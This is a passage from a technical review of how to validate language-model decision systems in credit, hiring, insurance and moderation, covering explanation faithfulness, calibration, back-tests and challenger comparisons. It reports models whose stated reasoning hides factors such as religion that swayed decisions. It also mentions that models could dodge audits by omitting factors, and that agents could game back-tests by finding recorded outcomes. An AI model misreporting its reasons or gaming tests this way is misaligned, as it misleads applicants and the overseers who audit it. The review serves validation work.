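Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful, though. For the Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those from other model families. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a plausible account of why anyone would give that answer, and only a few points from information the model has about itself. For the ten models with published figures, however, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. A lender can reasonably use these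 explanations to form a general picture of a model, but an average gain doesn't show that the explanation in one applicant's file is reliable.

An explanation can also mislead through what it omits. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for factors that change decisions without appearing as reasons in the model's written reasoning. The search works as follows:

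1. A language model reads 30 sample cases and proposes factors that might matter.
2. It writes two versions of each test case, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or weakens it.
3. The model under test decides both versions. If the decisions that change lean clearly in one direction, the factor has an effect.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions. The search reports the factor only if the reasoning cites it as a justification in at most 30% of them.

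The researchers tested seven models this way on hiring, loan and university admissions cases. Claude Sonnet 4 approved synthetic loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English and 4.4 points higher when the tone was formal. In hiring, QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish for a software job that didn't mention languages.

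Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or not, and the shifts are small. The 95% confidence intervals for a third of the reported effects include zero. Edits written by a language model can also change more than the intended factor, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason. But when the researchers planted 40 hidden preferences in one model's instructions, the search found 34 and got the direction right every time.

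In the religion example, the debt ratio given as the reason probably did matter, since it made the application a close call, but something else decided the outcome. A validator therefore can't treat a factor's absence from the reasoning as evidence that it had no effect. A mention doesn't prove that a factor had an effect, either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, against 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan cases it often noted an applicant's background but called it irrelevant.

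### A trace of race behind equal approvals

If a model's outputs look fair but its stated reasons can't be trusted, a validator can inspect its internal states, provided the model is open-weight. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) did this for mortgage applications. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England staff and doesn't represent the Bank's views.

One test used 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, which was typical of white Americans in one and Black Americans in the other. Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. Because so few decisions differed, the test rules out an overall gap of more than about one percentage point on these applications.

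A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference between these numbers for applications with white names and those with Black names. The difference grew from layer to layer but nearly vanished in the last one, and it was only about 1% of the total signal where they checked. They then amplified it inside the model to many times its natural size. When they shifted the 32 approved white-name applications in a sample of 100 pairs towards the Black-name pattern, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Shifting approved Black-name applications the other way had much less effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the refusals.

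The pattern varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the intervention most easily reversed approvals for applicants with Black-associated names, and in Llama-3.1-8B it produced incoherent output and no reliable reversals. In Gemma, amplifying the difference between names from the same racial group had much less effect, which suggests that race matters and not just any change of name. But those differences were also much smaller to begin with, so part of the contrast may come from a weaker intervention. A tool designed to break a model's internal numbers into recognisable concepts found none that corresponded to race.

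An internal trace that never reaches the output does not seem to have caused discrimination in these 1,500 cases. A model that reads names will register differences between them, just as a human underwriter does, and no applicant's file goes through an artificially amplified model. But a lender will eventually reword the prompt, switch to a new version or fine-tune the model on its own loans, and approvals that were equal under the old configuration may not stay equal. Tripathy and Buckmann found prompts that opened wide racial gaps without mentioning race. Because they used an automated search designed to create such gaps, their result shows that the equality can break but doesn't indicate how often ordinary changes would break it.

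A comparison of three models can't show whether the size of the internal trace predicts unequal decisions after lenders make ordinary changes to their systems. To find out, researchers could measure the trace in many configured systems, make those kinds of changes, and compare approvals again. If systems with large traces developed gaps more often, the measurement would be a useful early warning. If they didn't, lenders could rely on repeating the output test after every change. In the meantime, a lender can remove names from the prompt, although other details, such as the applicant's county, may still be associated with race.

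### Putting another model's reasons into words

Some lenders may prefer to let a conventional model make the decision and use a language model only to explain it. SHAP produces a table of numbers that few applicants could use, and a language model can turn that table into a letter. This is easier to validate because the letter can be checked against the table.

Language models copy the features they are given almost perfectly. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, gave three commercial models the ranked features behind 500 loan predictions from each of two credit models. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, a reference to delinquencies in the past two months instead of two years. But the models only had to list feature names, so the test couldn't show whether a letter written by a model would name the right feature but get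 its effect backwards.

The same language models did badly when they were given only the borrower's details and the predicted risk and had to infer the four most important features. On average they named between 6% and 23% of the correct features, compared with 17% for picking four of the 24 at random. Giving them two worked examples raised the best result to 52%. A language model that hasn't been given the attributions is guessing at the reasons for the other model's prediction, even if its letter sounds sensible.

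Errors about the direction of a feature's effect appear when attributions are turned into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education. Each model received the three most important features with their SHAP values.

| Model writing the explanation | Correct direction, all cases | Correct direction, German loans |
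|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 60.5% |

Most of the errors presented a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counterintuitively counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o-mini never described this effect correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. An applicant who believes one may try to change something that was helping them.

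These errors can fall more heavily on one group even when the model ignores group membership. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 explanations. More women than men had that much experience, so the model correctly told only 37% of women whether the most important feature had helped or hurt them, against 70% of men. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of rejected law school applicants, it told 38% of non-white applicants that race or gender had played no part in the decision, against 12% of white ones. These disclaimers left less room for the applicant's actual circumstances in letters limited to 250 words. There were no significant group differences with either of the two most accurate models when the protected characteristics were withheld.

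Software can catch many of these mistakes before a letter goes out. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined one letter written by Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, about an applicant who wanted to borrow a full year's income. The letter blamed the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had lowered the predicted risk, and omitted the loan size, which had raised it most. An error rate can't be estimated from one letter, but three simple checks would have stopped this one. They test whether every feature named was among those supplied, whether the letter gave the right direction for each feature's effect, and whether it included the most important feature. Pratama and Tseng recommend using a fixed template when a letter fails. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that instead sends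 errors of rank, direction or value back to the language model for correction.

A letter that accurately reports a model's feature attributions can still mislead the applicant, because the attributions themselves have weaknesses. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but agreed only weakly on the order, so the reasons given in a letter limited to four would depend on the method used. A previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 features under SHAP, apparently because the loan grade already reflected it. A letter based on the leading attributions would therefore mention a poor grade but omit the default that had helped to cause it.

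### What inspection can support in a validation file

Attributions can support limited statements about a configured system, for example that its scores for 250 sampled loans depended heavily on the grade and hardly at all on the term. The file should record the background applicants and the number of feature orders used, since both affect the result. The attributions should be recalculated when the prompt or model version changes. If an attribution looks odd, the validator can change that field in real applications and see how the decisions change.

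Validators can record the model's stated reasons in the file as claims to test. If the model cites debt as the reason for refusing an application, the validator can lower the debt and run the application again. Validators should also test factors the model doesn't mention, because a reviewer who checks only the stated reasons will never test religion if the reasoning omits it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reviewers who can check only some factors. If the model's report determines which factors they check, the model can keep a factor from being checked by leaving it out. Reserving a small share of the same checks for factors chosen without using the report removes the incentive to omit them.

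For explanations of another model's decision, the file can include something closer to a pass mark, such as the share of letters with every direction correct, broken down by group. Internal measurements require access to the model's weights, and on present evidence they are not enough to pass or fail a system. If a validator finds a trace of race or sex in the model's internal states, the useful thing to record is the result of the extra output tests that the finding prompted.

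## Back-tests against recorded outcomes: ranking and calibration

In a back-test, a validator runs the configured system on past cases with known results, without showing it those results, and compares its scores with what happened. The comparison tests how well the scores rank cases (measured by AUC) and whether they are calibrated, meaning accurate as probabilities. Calibration matters whenever a lender or insurer weighs the scores against potential financial gains or losses. Language models have usually been better at ranking cases than at estimating probabilities.

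### Measuring calibration

Scores are calibrated if, among all the cases with a given score r, a share r turns out positive:

P(positive | score = r) = r

Borrowers with a repayment score of 0.9 should therefore repay 90% of the time. Few cases have exactly the same score, so validators usually sort the scores into bands, often ten. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between scores and outcomes, with larger bands counting for more:

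ECE = sum over bands of (cases in band / all cases) × |share positive − average score|

Suppose a model scores 1,000 past loans for the chance of repayment, and gives only two different scores.

| Score | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 480 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 280 | 70% | 0.10 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10

A lender that needs 85% of borrowers to repay in order to break even would approve the 600 with a score of 0.9 and lose money, because only 80% of them repay. A test of ranking would miss this problem, since the group with the higher score did repay more often. Comparing averages would miss it too. The average score of 0.78 was close to the 76% repayment rate because scores that were too high in one band nearly cancelled scores that were too low in the other.

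A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the overall rate has an ECE of zero but can't tell cases apart. Validators therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one:

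Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. The model in the example scores 0.190, slightly worse than the 0.182 that would result from giving all 1,000 borrowers the overall rate of 0.76. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports this comparison as a Brier skill score, which is negative for any model that does worse than the overall rate.

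Small samples make both measures unreliable. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared language models' forecasts with success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. Where each success rate came from only 40 tasks, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have shown an expected calibration error (ECE) of about four percentage points by chance.

### What a test on census data found in 2024

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 language models, with 2 billion to 141 billion parameters, on data from the American Community Survey, which holds answers from about 3.2 million US residents. The researchers turned each person's answers into a short description and asked the model about a withheld fact: whether the person earned more than $50,000, had a job, had public health insurance, had changed address or had a long commute.

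The descriptions in these questions don't determine the answer. Two 50-year-olds with the same job and education can earn different amounts, so a calibrated model has to give many people a score somewhere in the middle. Most benchmark questions, by contrast, have one right answer, and a good model should be confident on them.

The researchers obtained scores in two ways. In the first, they gave the model two answers labelled A and B, compared the probabilities of the two tokens, and averaged over both orders of the answers. In the second, they asked the model directly for a probability between 0 and 1. The table gives results for income from a test on 160,000 people. A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests.

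| Model | AUC, multiple choice | ECE, multiple choice | AUC, stated number | ECE, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

With multiple-choice prompts, all the language models with at least 8 billion parameters ranked people better than logistic regression (AUC 0.79), a simple statistical formula that the researchers fitted to 1.5 million other respondents. XGBoost, a tree-based method like LightGBM, did better still, with an AUC of 0.90. But with those prompts, every language model had a much higher ECE than logistic regression (0.03) or XGBoost (close to zero).

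Instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of the multiple-choice scores. The base models were underconfident, with scores bunched around 0.5, while the tuned models' scores were often close to 0 or 1. For Llama 3 70B, tuning left the AUC unchanged but turned an average underconfidence of 7 percentage points into an overconfidence of 22. Tuning had a similar effect even when the model had little information about a person. When the description gave only place of birth and race, the tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B became less confident, but its scores were still much more spread out than the base version's.

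Asking for a number helped most of the tuned models. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but Llama 3 70B barely improved. Ranking became slightly worse, probably because the models stated few distinct numbers, which left many people tied.

GPT-4o mini's good result on income didn't carry over to other questions. With the same kind of prompt, its error was 0.23 for employment and 0.22 for change of address. Each of the five tasks had at least one well-calibrated model, but not always the same one. On change of address, even the ranking was poor: the best language model had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 for XGBoost. Cruz and colleagues conclude that users will probably always need some labelled data to check a model on their own task. This weakens one of the main attractions of language models, which is that they can be used without labelled data.

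Calibration can also differ between groups when the overall error is acceptable. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores averaging 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income, though most other models had smaller gaps. A lender that used scores with such a gap as a stand-in for income would hold Black applicants to a higher standard. A validator can find these gaps by computing the calibration error separately for each group.

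### What has changed with newer models

The 2024 pattern persisted through 2025. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) used 31 datasets and found a median ECE of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models often ranked cases well, but their scores were nearly all too high or nearly all too low.

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) cites reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are better calibrated, but the work it reviews mostly concerns questions with a right answer. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, found no such improvement when models judged texts. They asked eight models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, to rate texts for qualities such as politeness and hate speech, and to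 state how likely each rating was to fall within a set margin of the human rating. GPT-5-mini's ratings matched the human order best, with a rank correlation of 0.61, but its stated confidence was off by an average of 0.47. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had an error of only 0.18 when the researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities, although its ratings were less accurate.

The same study shows how this can mislead someone who keeps only the confident answers. GPT-5-nano labelled sentences from Federal Reserve meetings as favouring tighter or looser monetary policy, and the researchers estimated how strongly those labels followed inflation. Human labels gave a coefficient of 0.086 and the model's labels gave 0.048. When the researchers discarded every label with a confidence of 90 or less, the coefficient fell to 0.026, even further from the human result. An organisation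 that automates the cases where the model is most confident is selecting in the same way.

The newest evidence from real business records comes from Visa. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to score 10,000 payment records from 1 to 1,000, then converted the scores to probabilities. Ten percent of the records were positive, though Visa doesn't disclose what a positive case is. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, gave a median score of 0.965. The three best models had average scores between 0.06 and 0.11, close to the actual rate. GPT-6 Astra separated the classes most clearly, averaging 0.26 for positive records and 0.09 for negative ones.

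This is real progress, but the match with the 10% rate is partly due to the test's design, because Visa's researchers chose that share of positives. Positives are extremely rare among ordinary payments, so the same scores would be far too high there. None of the leading models could have done the job. At Visa's false-alarm limit, they caught no positive cases, while Visa's production model caught 37.5% on a larger test set. Coarse scores may partly explain the leading models' failure. GPT-6 Astra used 266 distinct values for the 10,000 records, and Claude Opus 4.5 used fewer than 50. If too many negative records share the highest score, any threshold that flags records will exceed the limit.

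These models had been given no Visa records with known outcomes, and a general-purpose model has no information about a particular company's rate of fraud or default unless someone supplies it. Supplying that rate may improve calibration. In *Scalable Delphi*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were given related past results before forecasting, and on the two benchmarks with 40 tasks per success rate, their calibration errors were no larger than chance alone could explain.

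Decision models return probabilities and no text, and their suppliers advertise them as well calibrated. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the strongest of these models better calibrated than every text-generating model it tested. The paper's own model, SII-Decision-27B, had an ECE of 0.015. But another decision model, Perplexity-Decider-v1.2, scored 99.9% of the payments in the Visa records between 0.59 and 0.69, although only 10% were positive.

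Rare events are a problem for Jev, the decision model from TypeSafe AI. Tang and Zheng report that its probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and that a study of 2.4 million answers found none below 0.01. If one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, even Jev's lowest score is ten times the fraud rate. An insurer would have to convert the scores before using them as probabilities.

Back-tests can't compare a model's estimate with a loan's true probability of default, because the records show only whether the loan defaulted. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated cases. One memo describes a healthcare company in a recession, with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, whose chance of default within a year is exactly 12.3% under the rules of the simulation. Of 16 models that each received 25 example memos with outcomes, Claude Sonnet 5.5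 came closest to the true default probabilities. Because the researchers invented the rules that determine default, the test measures how well a model learns risk from examples, not how much it knows about real borrowers.

### Repairing the scores with local data

If a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, the operator can often correct them with past outcomes. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

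log-odds of outcome = a × log-odds of score + b

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). For the 1,000 loans above, a = 0.30 and b = 0.73 turn the score of 0.9 into 0.8 and the score of 0.6 into 0.7. The lender that needs 85% repayment now approves nobody, which is right because neither group repays that often.

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the outcome rate observed at that score, and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher score has a lower rate. If three equally large groups, from lowest score to highest, repay 62%, 58% and 75% of the time, the first two become a single group at 60%. Because the method doesn't assume a particular curve, it can follow an irregular pattern that Platt scaling would miss, but it needs more data and creates ties.

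Wang and colleagues tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression with 1,000 labelled cases for each task. Platt scaling reduced GPT-5-mini's error from 0.53 to 0.03, and isotonic regression did about as well. The researchers warn that the corrected values often cluster around the overall rate, and they prefer temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant and keeps more of the spread. But in their results, GPT-5-mini had a better Brier score after Platt scaling (0.157) than after temperature scaling (0.249), which was barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The corrected values cluster mostly because the stated confidence contained little information.

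Recalibration corrects the level of the scores but can't improve a poor ranking. As long as the slope a is positive, Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the cases or the AUC. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) started with a simple prompt that asked GPT to act as a borrower with a given credit profile. The resulting predictions for LendingClub loans had an AUC of 0.505, too close to guessing for recalibration to help. AlMarri and colleagues got 0.61 to 0.67 from small models on loans from the same lender, so the prompt may largely explain the poor result.

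Another option is to train a small conventional classifier on the language model's labels and use the small classifier's probabilities. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) did this to infer Florida voters' race from their names. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.03 for a logistic classifier trained on a language model's labels. Wang and colleagues got a proportionally smaller reduction with a similar method, from 0.40 to 0.23. Neither method needs human labels for training, but the operator still needs real outcomes to check whether either one worked.

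*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that all such corrections add a property the model itself lacks. On this view, a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. That may be true, but a lender with accurate corrected probabilities has little reason to care where the accuracy came from and more reason to care how long it will last.

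A correction curve is valid only for the system configuration and population it was fitted on. If a recession lowers repayment among applicants whose files look the same as before, a curve fitted in good years will overestimate their chance of repaying. Visa's researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on billions of payment records and tested it on eight successive later periods without updating it. Its results rose and fell with those of the production model, and the researchers concluded that it would need the same monitoring and updating. Its recall, the share of positives it caught, was 81.5% as high for merchants missing from the training data as for a comparison group of merchants in the data.

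Changing the prompt can have just as large an effect. The curve that corrects GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice scores in the census test would distort its stated numbers, which were already nearly right. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording a question can also change how uncertain a model appears. Replacing the model is even riskier. On the Visa records, a curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to lower scores of about 0.9 to near 0.1. If the operator then switched to GPT-6 Astra and kept the curve, nearly every score would be close to zero.

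Each new curve needs fresh outcomes, and the validator must measure its accuracy on cases not used to fit it. This requires a large sample when positives are rare. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 frauds, too few to both fit and test a detailed curve.

### Applicants whose outcome nobody sees

A lender can find out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Old loan files contain outcomes only for accepted applicants, so a back-test can't count the refused applicants who would have repaid, or show what would happen if a new classifier approved people like them.

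*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates credit records in which every applicant's risk can be calculated. An earlier approval policy accepted 69% of applicants, and 3.3% of those defaulted. The default rate among all applicants was 8.7%, which implies about 21% among those refused. A lender with this history would have outcomes only for the accepted applicants, who were much safer than those it refused.

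How much this distorts a back-test depends on how the lender made its earlier decisions. Suppose the lender relied only on facts in the file, and the new classifier receives all of those facts. Then accepted and refused applicants with identical files have the same chance of default, so results for the accepted ones apply to both. The back-test still provides no evidence about kinds of applicant the lender always refused.

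The reasoning fails if loan officers also relied on something they didn't record, such as their impression of the applicant at a meeting, or if the new classifier receives fewer facts than the old policy used. For example, the old policy may have refused people close to their credit card limits, and the new prompt may omit card use. Among applicants who look identical in the prompt, those accepted in the past were then lighter card users and safer than those refused, so the back-test will be too favourable. This is a risk with language-model classifiers because their operators often pass on only selected fields or a summary of the file.

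The most direct way for the lender to measure errors among refusals is to approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and wait to see whether they repay. This costs money, since many of them will default, but more data on the applicants it normally approves won't reveal those errors.

### Cases the model may already know

A back-test also assumes that the model wasn't trained on the recorded outcomes. Ludwig and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could complete some descriptions of old congressional bills word for word. The public LendingClub records that AlMarri and colleagues used pose a similar risk, since they include outcomes and are older than the models.

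Comparing results on old and new data is one way to check for memorisation. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tested language models on 24 established datasets and eight that appeared after the models' training ended. The models did worse on the new ones, but so did TabPFN-3 Plus, a model for tables that isn't a language model. Its AUC fell from 0.772 to 0.695, so the new datasets were probably harder. This suggests that memorisation didn't raise the average score on the old datasets much, but with only eight new datasets, the comparison can't rule out that a model had memorised one of the old ones.

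Even when a model is tested on private files that weren't in its training data, it can still benefit from hindsight. Suppose a bank tests a 2026 model on a restaurant's loan application from January 2020. The training data didn't include the application, but it did include a lot about what happened to restaurants that spring. An underwriter in January 2020 didn't have that information, and the model won't have similar information about the future when it assesses next year's applicants. Removing dates from the file helps only if nothing else in it reveals the year.

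Loans issued after the model's training ended avoid both problems, but the bank must wait for them to mature. If the outcome takes two years to observe, the supplier may withdraw the model before the back-test is finished. An older open-weight model avoids the wait but is less capable. The bank can also use early signs of trouble, such as payments missed in the first six months, as a provisional outcome.

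If the classifier is an agent that can open files or search the web, it may find the recorded outcomes during the test. Dai and colleagues point out that an agent can reach perfect accuracy on their benchmark this way. A method that used only the memos could not, because they leave the outcome uncertain. Credit files also leave the outcome uncertain, so a bank should treat a nearly perfect back-test as a sign that information about the outcomes has leaked.

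### What counts as an outcome in each use

Back-tests are most convincing when the outcome is an event that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the case. Lending is the only one of the four uses that regularly produces such events.

| Use | Usual outcome on record | Cases without an outcome | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Repayment or default | Refused applicants | Months to years |
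| Hiring | Performance ratings, length of stay | Everyone not hired | Months to years |
| Insurance claims | An investigator's finding | Claims paid without investigation | Weeks to months |
| Content moderation | A moderator's decision | Posts nobody reviewed | Hours to days |

A repayment record shows only whether a borrower repaid on the terms the lender set. The same person might have defaulted at a higher interest rate. If a lender uses a new classifier to set rates as well as to approve loans, its old records may not cover the terms it would now offer.

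Hiring decisions are the hardest to back-test. An employer that hires 10 of 1,000 applicants gets performance data on only 1% of them, and all 10 impressed the same recruiters. Comparing these strong candidates with each other reveals little about how well a score separates strong candidates from weak ones. Performance ratings also partly reflect the supervisor's opinion. Large employers can pool data from many similar jobs, but most employers will never hire enough people to estimate calibration. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, hopes that nobody uses Jev to rank job applicants, since a bare number could conceal all sorts of bias. Without outcome data, an employer can't check that number against later performance.

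For insurance claims, the recorded outcome is usually an investigator's conclusion, though a few cases end in a confession or a court judgment. An insurer that pays a claim without investigating it normally records it as honest. If the old system missed a type of fraud, those claims are recorded as honest too, and a new classifier that detects them will appear to raise false alarms.

Most content moderation decisions have no later event to check them against. Whether a post breaks a harassment rule is a judgement, and the record contains the reviewer's judgement. Wang and colleagues found GPT-5-nano's confidence least reliable on hate speech, with an error of 0.66, but that error is measured against human ratings, which may be wrong.

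Insurers and platforms can get the missing labels more easily than lenders and employers, because they do not have to lend money or hire anyone to do so. A platform can send moderators a random sample of posts that the classifier passed, and an insurer can investigate a random sample of claims it would otherwise have paid. The platform can then recalibrate its scores on a sample that represents all its posts, so that a score of 0.8 means its moderators would remove about eight in ten posts with that score.

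## Comparisons with challenger models and human reviewers

A classifier with an AUC of 0.67 on past loans would help a lender whose current method reaches 0.60, but not one whose scorecard already reaches 0.73. Banks therefore compare a classifier with a challenger on the same cases. The challenger for a language-model classifier can be a scorecard, a small model trained on the organisation's own records, another language model, or the people who do the job now.

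### Running a fair comparison

Both systems should decide the same cases, and neither should have been trained on them. This rule is easy to break when one customer appears in the records several times. *V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting companies' financial distress, keeps all of a company's yearly records in the same data split so that no model is tested on a company that was in its training data.

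Both systems also need the same information. If the rival receives 40 fields and the prompt contains a summary of ten, the test mostly measures the effect of the summary. The information includes past outcomes, which a model trained on 50,000 old loans has learned from and a language model given only instructions doesn't have. Comparing those two is fair for a lender that owns the records and wants to pick a system, but it doesn't show how well the language model could do with the same records. To test that, the lender can fine-tune the language model on the records or put examples from them in the prompt. One design in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) looks up the labelled messages most similar to each new message and adds them to the prompt.

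Comparing a language model with an untuned challenger makes the language model look better than it should. In credit, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes gradient boosting, the family of tree methods that includes LightGBM and XGBoost, as often the strongest machine-learning benchmark. Linear and logistic models remain the reference for regulators and the industry. A lender can use both kinds as challengers, and should put as much work into tuning their settings as into wording the prompt. It should do all this tuning on separate validation cases.

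A fair comparison also requires both systems to select the same share or number of cases. If the language model approves 60% of applicants and the other system approves 80%, the language model's borrowers will probably default less often even if it ranks applicants worse. The lender should set both thresholds to approve the same share and then compare defaults. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) lists a similar measure, recall at a fixed approval rate, among those that reflect real screening better than AUC does. An insurer might instead fix the number of claims each system flags, for example at the 500 a month that its investigators can read.

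Because language models give many cases the same score, there may be no cutoff that selects exactly 500 claims. If 300 claims score above 90 and another 900 score exactly 90, the result depends on which 200 of the 900 the software picks. The validator can pick the 200 at random many times and report the average result.

Even on identical cases, a small difference may be luck. Suppose a language model and a challenger both decide 5,000 past cases.

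| | Challenger right | Challenger wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language model right | 4,300 | 100 |
| Language model wrong | 140 | 460 |

The challenger is right on 88.8% of the cases and the language model on 88.0%. McNemar's test compares them using only the 240 cases on which exactly one system was right, because the 4,760 that both got right or both got wrong can't show which is better. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right on about 120 of the 240.

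McNemar's statistic = (140 − 100)² / (140 + 100) = 40² / 240 = 6.7

Two equally accurate systems would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 100 tests (p is about 0.01). The accuracy figures alone could not have shown this. If the challenger alone had been right on 1,400 cases and the other system alone on 1,360, the difference in accuracy would still be 0.8 points, but the statistic would be 0.6 and p about 0.45.

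McNemar's test counts every error equally, so an insurer should run it separately on fraudulent and honest claims. It also assumes that cases are independent, but ten claims from the same customer are weaker evidence than ten from different customers. To compare AUCs, the validator can instead draw thousands of random samples from the test cases, with replacement, and measure how much the difference in AUC between the two systems varies.

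### Tables of numbers

Conventional models have usually outperformed language models on tabular data, as AlMarri and colleagues found with LightGBM on LendingClub loans. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open language models, without giving them examples, on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. A logistic regression with default settings, a much weaker model than LightGBM, still outperformed most of them on weighted-average F1. F1 combines precision and sensitivity and is low if either is low.

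When the applications were in JSON, a standard data format, none of the ten models beat the regression. On the German data, none beat even a rule that gives every applicant the same answer. A few models narrowly beat the regression when the tables were rewritten in other formats, and including up to eight examples in the prompt generally helped. But the test sets had only about 120 to 290 applications each, so these small wins could easily be due to chance.

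*V4FinBench* is a cleaner comparison because the researchers used the same sample of 20,000 records to fine-tune Llama-3-8B and train XGBoost, keeping part of it for validation. The full dataset contains about 1.1 million yearly records of companies in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia.

| Forecast of distress | AUC, Llama-3-8B | AUC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.825 | 0.995 |
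| One year ahead | 0.568 | 0.937 |
| Three years ahead | 0.517 | 0.879 |
| Five years ahead | 0.553 | 0.811 |

The first row overstates how well XGBoost forecasts distress. The benchmark defines distress by three ratios from a company's last accounts, so a model forecasting the current year can largely work out the answer from the figures it is given. The later rows are real forecasts, and Llama's performance on them was close to guessing. Only about 60 of the 20,000 records for the one-year forecast were distressed companies, and XGBoost learned far more from them than Llama did.

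Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, by putting the whole training table and the test rows into a single prompt. The model had no tools and could not run code. On 11 small datasets, it closed on average only 42% of the gap between always guessing the most common class and using the best conventional method.

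The number of columns seems to be the main problem. Garnelo and Czarnecki used random weights to combine the columns of 31 datasets into new columns, so they could vary the number of columns while roughly preserving the information. Claude was the only one of nine methods that got worse as columns were added. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class. It could still find and copy an answer hidden among 60 columns, so the problem wasn't reading the table.

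This experiment removed one advantage that a language model has with real loan files. A mixed column has no meaning, whereas a model may have learned something useful in training about a field called "missed payments". But in Visa's test on real payment records, the conventional production model also clearly beat the language models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem by training a boosted tree itself, and the bank would then have to validate that tree.

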